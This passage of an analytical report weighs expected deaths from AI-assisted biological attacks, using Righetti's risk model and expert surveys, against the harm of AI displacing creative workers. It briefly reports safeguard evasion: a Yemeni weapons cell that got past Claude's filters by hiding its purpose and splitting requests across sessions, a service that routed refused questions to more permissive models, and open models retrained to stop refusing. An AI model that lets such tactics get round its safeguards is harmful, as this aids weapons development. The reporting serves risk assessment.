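Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, drew a harder conclusion in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026). Weber argued that because Russia, China and North Korea are developing banned biological weapons, their researchers must not have these models at all. Koblentz and Weber could both be right, since someone who can't tell whether a project is military can still think the risk of helping it is too high.

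The five cases are weak evidence of uplift. Saving an hour or a week on a grant application is a real benefit to a trained virologist, but the virologist could have written it anyway. The cases also can't show how often such cases occur, because Anthropic picked them as notable examples, sees only its own users, and misses anyone who hides well enough. When the company reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

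### Attacks in which someone asked a chatbot

The clearest examples of attackers consulting AI involve explosives. On 1 January 2025, a US special forces soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel after shooting himself inside the truck. Seven people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and fireworks. OpenAI replied that the answers contained only information already public on the internet, and that they included warnings. He had military training and bought his materials legally, so the chatbot probably did little more than save him some searching.

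In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. According to a federal court filing, he used an AI chat program to research explosives. Prosecutors also alleged that another man shipped him a large quantity of a chemical for the bomb and experimented with him. The other man's help appears to have mattered far more than the chatbot's, although we can't know for sure what would have happened without AI.

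AI contributed more to a weapons project in northern Yemen. Anthropic found a cell there that was developing guided rockets and missiles. The members already had hardware and expertise but lacked programmers, so they used several copies of Claude in place of human software engineers. Anthropic's filters blocked many of the requests, but the cell hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and came back to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic closed the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

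There was still no known biological attack involving AI when Transformer reviewed the subject in early 2026.

### Skill, materials and intent

Sceptics point out that biological attacks were already rare before chatbots existed. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concludes that people with the skills to carry out such an attack seldom want to. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer that most people "don't want to do terrorism". If attacks are rare mainly because few people intend them, AI that teaches the skills would change little.

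An attacker also needs equipment, a place to work unnoticed, and materials such as a pathogen, which a chatbot can't supply. Some companies that make DNA to order check what customers are buying, and Batalis and Manheim both think gaps in ordinary biosecurity measures like this deserve more attention than AI does. The checks are a limited barrier, because in February 2026 no US law required them, and current models with their safeguards removed do well on tests of evading them.

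Practical skill is the barrier that coaching is most likely to erode. Götting's team designed the Virology Capabilities Test to measure hands-on knowledge and was shocked by how well o3 did. Götting thinks people may call this knowledge tacit only because nobody can remember so many scattered facts without years of experience, whereas a language model can. If he is right, some of what laboratories have always taught by apprenticeship can be written down, but the laboratory trial suggests that a novice could not yet make much use of it in 2025.

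Such coaching can add to the danger even when other barriers remain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to make a weapon, that one in 20 of them can get the materials, and that one in 50 has the skill. If the two are unrelated, we would expect one person to succeed. If AI coaching makes the skill 1.4 times as common, the expected number rises to 1.4. Making the materials harder to get would lower both numbers, but coaching would still increase the total by 40%.

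Skill and access to materials are related, though, because people who work in laboratories tend to have both. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about such people than about novices. A resentful virologist with a research post already has the equipment and the manual skill, and can tell a good answer from a bad one. She may lack knowledge of a neighbouring specialty, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts could use AI to fill that kind of gap. The two trials of February 2026 tested only novices, so they provide almost no information about people like her.

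## How likely and how deadly would an AI-assisted attack be?

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, cites a count of nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019. Five of the nine died from the 2001 anthrax letters. The FBI's suspect, Bruce Ivins, was an anthrax researcher who would not have needed a chatbot's help.

Even well-funded attackers have killed fewer people than one might expect. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. After several failed attempts to make biological agents, it turned to the nerve gas sarin and killed around 20 people in two attacks in 1994 and 1995. By comparison, a single truck bomb in Oklahoma City killed 168 people in 1995.

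If AI made biological terrorism a hundred times deadlier than it was in those 50 years, the toll would still be only 18 deaths a year. The larger worry is that terrorists could start an epidemic by releasing a contagious virus, which they have never done. The lack of such an epidemic in 50 years is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance were 0.15% a year, there would be a 93% probability of going 50 years without one, and at 1% a year the probability would still be 61%. The record would be surprising only if the yearly chance had been above about 6%.

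### A model of one kind of attack

Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, estimated the risk from "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without orders from a state or a terrorist organisation. He counts an outbreak as an epidemic if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years. His model multiplies six numbers:

- how many people have the education and money to try
- what share of them could make a known virus in a working laboratory
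- what share of those could also get past obstacles such as supplier checks and the police
- what share would attempt it in a given year
- how often a released virus would start an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

He had fairly good data for the first of these, from statistics on degrees and wealth, and for the last, from the history of natural epidemics. He based the other four mostly on judgement. For example, to estimate how many attackers would get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, he looked at plots against US presidents, major heists and past attempts to obtain unconventional weapons.

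His main AI scenario assumes that a future model has passed two tests. In a controlled trial, the model raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make an influenza virus within three months by 10 percentage points. It also helps such graduates write an attack plan that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. The scenario also assumes nobody adds further safeguards in response.

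The table shows his central inputs, with an arrow wherever AI changes one. The last row is the product of the rows above it.

| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Of those, could get past other obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
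| Would try in a year, per million able to succeed | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of a release | 0.59% → 1.17% | 0.16% → 3.43% | 0.03% → 1.04% |

Together, the three groups have a yearly chance of a release of about 0.8% without AI and 5.6% with it. Righetti thinks one release in five would start an epidemic, which brings the figures down to 0.15% and 1.1%. His published results are 0.15% and about 1.0%, from computer simulations that draw each input at random from a range. (His summary tables label the third row as the share of attackers who would be stopped, but the arithmetic works only if it is the share who succeed.)

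In this model, AI changes who the likely attacker is. Biologists with doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk without AI, but with AI about 60% comes from graduates without that training. In the simulations, the number of people able to engineer a virus grows about elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic grows only sevenfold, because Righetti thinks the newly able people are less likely to try.

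Part of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that non-biologists would try twice as often, because more people would try if they expected to succeed. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Without the doubling, the chance of an epidemic would rise to about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

### From epidemics to expected deaths

Righetti reports that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the extra 12,000 at roughly $100 billion, using a US government figure for the value of a statistical life. The ranges, which cover 90% of his simulations, are very wide:

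| | Without the new AI abilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The top of Righetti's range without AI is higher than his central estimate with it, so he is less certain about today's risk than about whether AI would increase it. Much of the uncertainty affects both estimates. If terrorists are ten times as interested in viruses as he thinks, both are too low, but the ratio between them changes much less.

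The 14,000 figure is also the median of the simulations, whereas expected harm is the mean. For example, three simulations with 1,000, 14,000 and 300,000 deaths have a median of 14,000 and a mean of 105,000. If Righetti's results have the skewed shape that he assumes for most of his inputs, the mean is about four times the median, or more than 50,000 deaths a year. Multiplying his central inputs gives about 28,000. Reporting the median makes some sense because the mean depends heavily on the most extreme simulations, which are the least reliable. But 12,000 extra deaths is probably too low as a summary of his own beliefs.

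A third test covers discovering new viruses that could cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. If AI also passed that test, his estimate would rise to about 50,000 deaths a year, mostly because the epidemics would be deadlier.

Righetti asked six specialists and five "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events in general, to review the model and enter their own numbers. Their median estimate of expected deaths was 2,000 a year without AI and 8,000 with it, and their estimates with AI ranged from 550 to 250,000. They put the chance of an epidemic at 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. The reviewers had read Righetti's estimates in a draft before giving their own, so their figures only weakly support his. They still disagreed so much that some of their 90% ranges did not overlap.

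### A larger survey

The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. In its paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of troubleshooting questions on which recent models do well.

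The survey and Righetti's model both give a roughly fivefold to sevenfold increase, but the estimates are not independent. Righetti used the survey's answers as one source for his inputs and chose his five superforecasters from among its participants. The estimates also cover different events, because the survey's epidemic has to kill ten times as many people but can have any human cause, including a state.

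Two of the survey's answers suggest that its numbers are less exact than they look. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 1.5% if AI scored well on a written test. The first development would surely be more dangerous. Perhaps the experts took the test score as a sign of many other abilities, including some that would help specialists. Either way, the difference between the estimates probably means very little.

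The experts thought two safeguards together would lower the 1.25% to 0.4%, removing about nine tenths of the increase. AI companies would keep their most capable models closed and make their protections harder to get around, and major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check both customers and orders.

More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about harm from AI in general for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters gave 70%. Most of that probability comes from causes other than the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The forecasters thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. They placed deliberate use as a weapon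 in a lower tier, with transport accidents.

The panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave it a 1% chance by 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. Those numbers include every route to such a catastrophe, so they aren't estimates for biological attacks alone.

### Have AI models passed the tests?

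Most of the survey's participants had expected AI to match the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025. The experts' forecast for 2028 is therefore already 1.5% if read literally, though that reading puts too much weight on one test. People who imagined such a model arriving in the 2030s probably imagined one that could do many other things too.

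The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the closest thing to Righetti's first test, and the models of mid-2025 did not pass it. At the top of the trial's statistical range, the gain would be about 11 percentage points, barely above his threshold. But the trial lasted eight weeks instead of the three months in Righetti's test, and it used a different virus.

It is much less clear whether the models of 2026 would pass. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. For one of the core tasks, the original analysis had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials. Judging by the notebooks, only 29 appeared to have used a workable plan, and 12 of those succeeded. Bad planning therefore caused many failures that readers of the original analysis could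 have blamed on poor lab skills. Newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that led to those bad plans.

If all 60 people who requested materials had worked from a sound plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed this task instead of 12, a gain of 17 percentage points. This overstates the AI's effect, because the people who chose a good plan were probably more able, and it covers only one task in the process. Still, it makes a 10-point gain from current models quite believable.

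OpenAI treats its GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in biological and chemical risk, and Anthropic assumes that its models could help people make known weapons, but neither judgement includes an estimate of how many more graduates would succeed. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of 2026 models, and no public result showing that any of them has passed Righetti's planning test. The threshold for that test is 7 out of 9, and teams using only the internet scored about 3.5 in 2023.

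The discovery of dangerous new viruses seems further off, since Anthropic's assumption does not cover new weapons. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, notes that scientists recently used AI to produce new viruses and argues for building defences before the danger is undeniable. But making a new virus is much easier than making one that spreads among people and kills them.

The estimate of 12,000 extra deaths a year applies only if today's models would pass both tests. If there is a one-in-three chance that they would, the expected number is about 4,000 a year. This figure assumes that models below the thresholds add no deaths, and it does not account for safeguards.

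### How far to trust the numbers

Anterola and colleagues declined to put numbers on how often people attempt biological attacks or how many would die. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) found the research behind such estimates "nascent, often speculative in nature", or limited in its methods. The laboratory trial has since improved the evidence on skill, but not on motives.

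Multiplying guesses can compound their errors. If all six of Righetti's inputs are too high by a factor of two, his answer is too high by a factor of 64. If the errors are independent, some will cancel, and the typical error will be closer to a factor of five or six. Anyone who calls the risk large or negligible must have some view of these inputs, so leaving them unstated would not help. Because the model states them, a critic can say which number is wrong.

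The most uncertain number is the share of capable people who would attempt an attack. Righetti's central estimate for biologists is 0.3 per million a year, with a range of 0.03 to 3. He found about two science graduates in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one. The survey's participants gave far higher rates, which he partly set aside as unreasonable or as misreadings of the question. At the top of his range, 3 per million, the risk of an epidemic without AI help would be about 1.2% a year, which is higher than his central estimate with AI help.

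Experts have also misjudged AI in both directions. They expected it to take at least five years longer than it did to match virologists on a test. Specialists and forecasters also expected AI to help many more novices in the laboratory trial than it did. Correcting for only one of these errors would be a mistake, because the first makes the danger look too distant and the second makes it look too large.

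The experts may also be wrong about what people can do without AI. The median survey respondent thought that 0.8% of graduates could make an influenza virus if they worked at it for three months. In the trial, 6.6% of the internet-only group finished the core tasks in eight weeks. Those tasks were different and may have been easier, but the result is a reason to suspect that novices are already more capable than the experts thought. If so, the baseline risk is higher and AI can add less to it.

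### The rarity of attackers

The model already accounts for the sceptics' point that trained biologists almost never attack anyone. It implies that all the world's capable biologists combined would carry out one release roughly every 170 years.

Biologists may be a poor guide to how other people would use the same skills. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes a view on which very few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one, so AI is dangerous because it could give the skills to people who already have the motive. On this view, the good behaviour of biologists is little comfort, because becoming one takes many years of steady work and people bent on mass murder may seldom get that far.

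But would-be killers also have easier options. Most terrorists want attention for a cause, which a bomb can bring them, and an epidemic might kill their own supporters. Righetti also estimates that of those willing to spend a month on such a project, about a third would spend three months and only 8% would spend a year. So AI would have to shorten the work to a few months, not just make it possible, before most of them could succeed. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) is less reassuring. It argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

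### States, groups and other weapons

Righetti calls his result a lower bound on total biological risk, because it leaves out states, larger organisations and every weapon that does not spread from person to person. Leaving out states matters most. Rhodesia's chemical and biological weapons programme killed hundreds of African nationalists in the 1970s, many times the number killed by biological terrorism in half a century. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, describes some of the users in Anthropic's recent cases as state-backed research groups. The headline goes further than Anthropic did, but state-backed groups have money and laboratories that no lone attacker has.

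States with weapons programmes already employ experts, so AI may add less to their chance of success. It might instead make their weapons deadlier, but nobody has credibly quantified that effect.

Non-contagious weapons probably add fewer deaths. Righetti notes that reaching 1,000 expected deaths a year would take more than ten biological attacks annually that each killed over 100 people. The main exception is a very large release of anthrax. The US Office of Technology Assessment estimated in 1993 that one over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, but it would take about 20,000 times as much anthrax as the letters of 2001 contained. That is more plausible for a state or a rich organisation than for one person. Chemical weapons and explosives are easier to make than viruses and have killed far more people, but the harm from each attack is limited because it does not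 spread by itself.

### What one company's refusals cannot prevent

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. This arrangement works because the model runs on computers that Anthropic controls, so the company can filter each request, close an account and fix a weakness after someone finds it. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this, because users run their own copies and can retrain them to stop refusing requests.

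An attacker also needs only one adequate model. Suppose the best closed model would raise a novice's chance of success by 10 percentage points, and an open one would raise it by 8. If the closed model's maker blocks every dangerous request, the novice switches to the open model and loses only 2 points, so perfect refusals by one company would remove a fifth of the added risk. Something similar has already happened between closed models. When Claude refused questions, one service sent them to more permissive competitors.

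Refusals by closed models are still useful if open models lag behind. If an open model reaches a dangerous level of ability a year after the closed ones, refusals give a year to strengthen other defences. Developers of open models can also remove dangerous material from the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, though a user who has the missing documents might be able to restore the knowledge.

Some of the relevant models are biology tools rather than chatbots. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines one that has an openly available version. The paper judges that access to ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though it acknowledges that this judgement is subjective. A chatbot company's refusals would have no effect on someone using such a tool directly.

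For this reason, the survey's drop from 1.25% to 0.4% should not be credited to refusals alone. The lower figure assumed both that the most capable models were closed and that DNA suppliers had to screen their orders. Where capable open models are available, the first assumption fails and reducing the risk depends more on screening, which applies to every customer, whichever model gave the advice.

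## What do the two harms come to on a common scale?

If current AI models had the abilities in Righetti's main scenario, they would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Generative AI has probably cost creative workers between 2% and 10% of their pay. One way to compare the two harms is to estimate how many people would have to lose their work to AI each year for the total harm to equal that of those deaths. If AI displaces more people than this break-even number, displacement is the larger harm.

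The calculation below is original to this report. It combines research on laid-off factory workers, past epidemics and freelance markets with several guesses. It could reveal a hundredfold difference between the harms, but not a twofold one.

### What losing a job does to people

Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used Social Security records to follow American men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. The men were 50 or younger and had worked at least three years for a firm with 50 or more employees. In the first year, they earned less than similar men who had kept their jobs. The gap was 25% of their former pay for those laid off in an economic expansion and 39% for those laid off in a recession. Most found work again, but usually at lower pay. Ten to twenty years later, the gap was still about 10% for those laid off in expansions and 15% to 20% for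 those laid off in recessions.

To add up these losses, Davis and von Wachter discounted them by 5% a year, so that a dollar lost later counts for less than a dollar lost today. Over 20 years the men lost an average of 1.7 years of their former pay. The loss was 1.4 years when national unemployment was below 6% and 2.8 years when it was above 8%. Women in similar jobs lost an average of 1.5 years of pay.

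Such layoffs are among the most damaging kinds of job loss. Davis and von Wachter write that many job losses, perhaps most, involve little financial loss or other hardship.

Losing a job can also shorten a person's life. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter studied men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same employer throughout the late 1970s and lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the 1980s. In the year after the layoff, their death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected. Twenty years later it was still 10% to 15% higher. A man who loses his job at 40 loses 1.0 to 1.5 years of life if that increase lasts for the rest of his life. The effect was much smaller for men who lost their jobs close to retirement.

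The layoffs themselves probably caused most of the extra deaths. Firms could have laid off their least healthy workers, so Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with everyone at stable firms. A firm's choice of whom to dismiss can't affect that comparison, which gave a similar result after they adjusted for the share of workers who had left.

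But Pennsylvania was in a severe slump in the early 1980s. Davis and von Wachter call these mortality figures "a very bad case scenario" and expect smaller effects in most other times and places. Job loss has also been linked to higher mortality outside the United States. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* used Dutch records and found that a firm's sudden closure raised older male workers' chance of dying within five years by 0.60 percentage points.

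Unemployment also makes people less satisfied with their lives. *On the Misery of Losing Self-employment* (Hetschko, 2016) found in German survey data that satisfaction falls considerably more for self-employed people than for employees when they lose their work. On a scale from 0 to 10, the fall in such data is about 1.4 points for the self-employed and about one point for employees whose company closes. Self-employed people who move straight into a salaried job are, on average, no less satisfied afterwards, though many of them presumably wanted to move.

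### Would an illustrator lose as much as a steelworker?

A freelance illustrator's loss could be smaller than these employees' losses. She usually loses clients one at a time and may keep some of them. Long-serving employees also tend to earn a premium at their own firm, which they lose for good when they leave, and a freelancer has none to lose. Davis and von Wachter found somewhat smaller losses among men who had spent only three to five years with their employer.

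Other differences could make her loss larger. Freelancers are less likely to qualify for unemployment benefits. Laid-off workers who quickly found a stable job in their old industry recovered more of their income, but she can't easily do that if AI is reducing demand for illustration everywhere. Pennsylvania steelworkers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when their whole industry was shrinking.

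No study has measured how losing work to AI affects creative workers' lifespans, but we can make a rough guess from the Pennsylvania data. In those data, a 10% fall in long-term earnings is associated with a death rate about 5% higher. Workers laid off during an economic expansion typically have a lasting 10% loss of pay. Since a 10% to 15% increase in the death rate shortened lives by 1.0 to 1.5 years, a 5% increase would shorten them by about half a year.

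That guess may be too high. Sullivan and von Wachter do not claim that lower earnings caused the deaths, because something else, such as depression, could both reduce a person's pay and shorten their life. A slow loss of commissions may also cause less acute stress than a factory closure.

### The value of a statistical life

Comparing lost pay with deaths requires putting a price on the risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $87.50 to reduce their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $8.75 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. Economists call the $8.75 million the value of a statistical life. It measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not what a particular person's life is worth or what a family should receive after a death.

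Righetti used this figure, which follows US government guidance, to convert 12,000 deaths into roughly $100 billion ($105 billion before rounding). Other official values differ. The US Department of Transportation, for example, uses $14.2 million for 2025. Righetti also lists values of $1.3 million to $3 million that may suit the world as a whole, because people with lower incomes can afford to spend less on safety.

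Both sides of the comparison have to use the same country's prices. Combining an American value of life with the wages of designers in Bangladesh would make almost any number of lost jobs look small beside one death. In American prices, the value of a life, $8.75 million, is 125 times a salary of $70,000. One of the global values, about $1.5 million, is also around 125 times the average person's yearly consumption, which Righetti puts at $12,000. Using global figures on both sides would therefore change the break-even point very little.

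A single value per death also ignores age. It counts the deaths of an 80-year-old and a 10-year-old as equal losses, although the child loses many more years of life. Officials disagree about whether to correct for this. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission planned to double the value for children (Federal Register, 2026) but later dropped the plan. The economist W. Kip Viscusi had objected that there was "no sound rationale" for it.

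The harms can also be measured in years of life lost. Righetti cites a historical average of about 30 years lost per epidemic death, with a range of 15 to 50. At 30 years each, 12,000 deaths amount to 360,000 years of life lost.

### The break-even point

The table applies the full losses from the two American studies to workers paid $70,000 a year. The last row values each lost year of life at $292,000, which is $8.75 million divided by 30.

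| What the comparison counts | Loss from 12,000 deaths | Loss per displaced worker | Break-even, workers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 360,000 years | 1.0 to 1.5 years | 240,000 to 360,000 |
| Lost pay against the value of the deaths | $105 billion | $98,000 to $196,000 | 540,000 to 1.1 million |
| Lost pay and years of life together | $105 billion | $390,000 to $634,000 | 170,000 to 270,000 |

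If the typical victim is middle-aged, each death might mean 40 lost years instead of 30. That would raise the first range to 320,000 to 480,000 and the last to 200,000 to 330,000. If an epidemic mostly killed old people, as COVID-19 did, the first range could fall to 120,000 to 180,000.

Counting only lost pay understates the harm from AI, because it leaves out the shorter lives of people who lose their jobs. But adding the value of the lost years to the lost pay can count some of the harm twice. If people with less money choose to spend less on their health, their lost pay already accounts for the harm from that choice. Sullivan and von Wachter think most of the value of the lost years should still be added, partly because Americans pay directly for only a small fraction of their health care.

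The last row almost certainly overstates the harm to a typical creative worker, because it assumes that AI shortens her life as much as the slump shortened the lives of Pennsylvania's steelworkers. A more moderate case uses 1.6 years of lost pay, the average for a layoff in an expansion, and the guess of half a year of lost life. Each displaced worker then loses $112,000 in pay and life valued at $146,000, a total of $258,000. The break-even point is about 410,000 displaced workers a year.

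Measuring both harms by life satisfaction gives a higher figure. If each of the 12,000 people killed in the epidemic would have rated their life at 6 out of 10 in each of the 30 lost years, together they lose about 2.2 million points, where a point is one point on the scale for one year. If a year of unemployment lowers a freelancer's life satisfaction by 1.4 points, it would take about 1.5 million unemployed freelancers to match the deaths, or half as many if each were unemployed for two years. This treats a life rated 0 as no better than death, which many people would dispute, and it leaves out any effect of unemployment on lifespan.

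### How many creative workers does AI displace?

Righetti's 12,000 deaths could happen anywhere in the world, so the fair comparison is with job displacement worldwide. If AI caused 100,000 American payroll job losses over four years, the top of the range estimated earlier, that would be 25,000 a year, far below 410,000. Comparing American job losses with deaths worldwide would make weapons misuse look like the much larger harm, mostly because it leaves out creative workers in other countries.

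Estimates from before ChatGPT suggest that roughly 30 million people worldwide work in creative industries. If AI has taken 2% to 10% of their paid work, the loss equals 600,000 to 3 million jobs, counting two illustrators who each lose half their work as one displaced worker. Spread over the four years since image generators and ChatGPT came out, that is 150,000 to 750,000 a year, with a midpoint of 450,000.

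This estimate is very rough. Outside rich countries, AI may have taken a smaller share of work where fewer clients use it, or a larger share where freelancers depend on cheap design work for foreign clients. The 30 million also include people who do no creative work, such as accountants at film studios. If the estimate used 50 million workers instead, the range would be 250,000 to 1.25 million.

The two harms are about equal by these estimates. The estimate is 450,000 displaced workers, and displacement would do as much harm as weapons misuse at 410,000. The closeness is partly luck, since a few different guesses could easily have changed either number by a factor of three. Which harm is larger therefore depends on the assumptions.

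A simpler check gives a similar answer without using the layoff studies. The $105 billion cost of the deaths equals a year's pay for 1.5 million people earning $70,000, or 5% of the total pay of 30 million creative workers. The estimated loss to creative workers is 2% to 10%, so it could be smaller or larger than the cost of the deaths. This check overstates the harm of displacement by leaving out what displaced workers earn in other jobs, and understates it by leaving out any effect on their health.

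### Which assumptions change the answer?

Each row below changes one part of the moderate case and leaves the rest alone.

| Assumption | Break-even, workers a year | Larger harm if AI displaces 450,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate case: 12,000 deaths, $258,000 lost per worker | 410,000 | About equal |
| 24,000 deaths, the product of Righetti's central inputs | 810,000 | Weapons misuse |
| 50,000 deaths, if AI also helps discover dangerous viruses | 1.7 million | Weapons misuse |
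| 6,000 deaths, from his reviewers' estimates | 200,000 | Displacement |
| 4,000 deaths, if there is a one-in-three chance that today's models pass his tests | 140,000 | Displacement |
| 1,200 deaths, if safeguards remove nine tenths of the added risk | 41,000 | Displacement |
| Losing creative work costs 1.25 years of life | 220,000 | Displacement |
| Losing creative work does not shorten lives | 940,000 | Weapons misuse |
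| Buyers' gains cancel workers' lost pay | 720,000 | Weapons misuse |

The number of deaths matters most because it is the least certain input. Righetti's 12,000 is the difference between two medians, whereas expected harm is a mean, and multiplying his central inputs gives about twice as many deaths. His reviewers were less worried, and their median estimates imply 6,000 extra deaths. Among the six reviewers who were subject-matter experts, the median was 5,000 deaths without AI and 7,000 with it. That difference of 2,000 would lower the break-even to about 68,000 workers, although subtracting medians is a crude way to summarise six people who disagreed widely.

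Righetti estimated the risk without new safeguards to help decision-makers judge what safeguards are worth. He thinks existing measures could reduce that risk substantially. If those measures worked as well as forecasters in the earlier biosecurity survey expected, displacement would be about eleven times the break-even number. But if a capable open-weight model becomes available, safeguards would remove much less of the risk.

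Using DOT's $14.2 million value of life raises the break-even only to about 490,000. The deaths then cost $170 billion instead of $105 billion, but the half-year of life that each displaced worker loses also costs more. If the calculation left out that lost half-year, the break-even would rise to about 1.5 million.

The timing of the two harms also differs. Most epidemic victims would lose years that start immediately, while a worker displaced at 40 may lose a year in her seventies. If we discount future years of life by 3% a year, as economists often do with money, a year lost three decades from now counts for about 40% of a year lost today. In the comparison of life-years alone, this would raise the break-even by roughly 60%. Many people would reject such discounting because it makes a person's life count for less merely for being in the future.

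### Subtracting what other people gain

The calculation so far includes only workers' losses, not the gains to clients and new users. If those gains equal the lost pay, the only remaining harm from displacement is the lost years of life. If each displaced worker loses half a year, 720,000 of them would lose as many years as 12,000 epidemic victims. Weapons misuse is then the larger harm, unless displacement is near the top of its range.

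Subtracting the gains has an even larger effect if they exceed the lost pay, as they did in the earlier market example. If every dollar counts equally, the surplus would also offset some of the lost years of life. If displacement did not shorten lives, society would gain from it overall, and no number of displaced workers would reach the break-even point.

Counting a dollar as worth more to a poorer person reduces this effect. In the worst weighted version of that example, each dollar of lost pay left a net loss of 78 cents after everyone else's gains. At that rate, the break-even would be about 450,000 displaced workers, which is also the middle estimate.

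The weapons estimate needs a similar correction, because the same biological knowledge also makes medical research easier. About 60 million people die every year, so AI would offset all 12,000 deaths if medical research that depended on it prevented one death in 5,000. Nobody knows whether it already does. Even if it does, that may not justify tolerating the weapons risk, because safeguards might remove most of that risk while still letting medical researchers use the models.

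### If displacement spreads to every occupation

AI could easily pass the break-even point if it displaced workers throughout the economy. Davis and von Wachter cite US government figures showing that 6.9 million Americans with at least three years in their jobs were laid off between 2007 and 2009, or 2.3 million a year. To pass the break-even point, AI would need to cause less than a fifth as many serious job losses a year worldwide. American employers were also laying off about 9 million people every quarter in 2011, so an increase of a little over 1% would add more than 410,000 layoffs a year, though many of those people would quickly find similar work.

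All job losses should be compared with all harmful uses of AI. Adding the earlier example of $25 billion in extra cybercrime damage would raise the break-even to about 500,000 workers, and including fraud, blackmail and attacks by states would raise it further. Widespread job loss would probably still exceed the break-even, but the evidence so far shows little effect of AI on total employment.

### What the calculation leaves out

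The largest omission on the creative side is cultural loss, which has no accepted price. Under the higher of the two invented totals, American adults might pay $12.5 billion a year to keep human illustrators or novelists at work, which is about an eighth of the cost of the deaths. Counting people in other countries would raise the total.

The calculation also leaves out the families of displaced workers. Davis and von Wachter describe research finding that children did worse at school after a parent lost a job, and that a lasting fall in fathers' earnings reduced their sons' later earnings. People who keep their jobs can suffer too. Polls after the 2008 financial crisis recorded a large rise in workers' anxiety about their prospects, and Davis and von Wachter consider such fear a significant harm in itself. Many illustrators who have not yet lost a client to AI probably share it.

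An epidemic would do much harm besides killing people. Righetti estimates about $570,000 of lost economic output for each death, which would add only $7 billion a year to the $105 billion. That is an average over many years, and a single epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would cost about $1.4 trillion in output. His estimate of economic damage leaves out long-term illness, lost schooling, and what people would lose if they became afraid to travel or see their friends, or if governments reacted to a deliberate attack by restricting biological research and increasing surveillance of their citizens. Poorer countries may suffer proportionally more, and a dollar figure based on total output gives their losses little weight.

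The estimate of 12,000 deaths also leaves out attacks by states and larger organisations, and all weapons that are not contagious. The 30 million figure excludes workers outside the creative industries who sometimes earn money from writing or design. These omissions could be larger than the difference between 410,000 and 450,000, so the calculation cannot establish which harm is larger. Better evidence on whether losing creative work shortens people's lives would help, because changing that assumption moves the break-even from 220,000 to 940,000 workers.

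## Should the larger expected cost decide the ranking?

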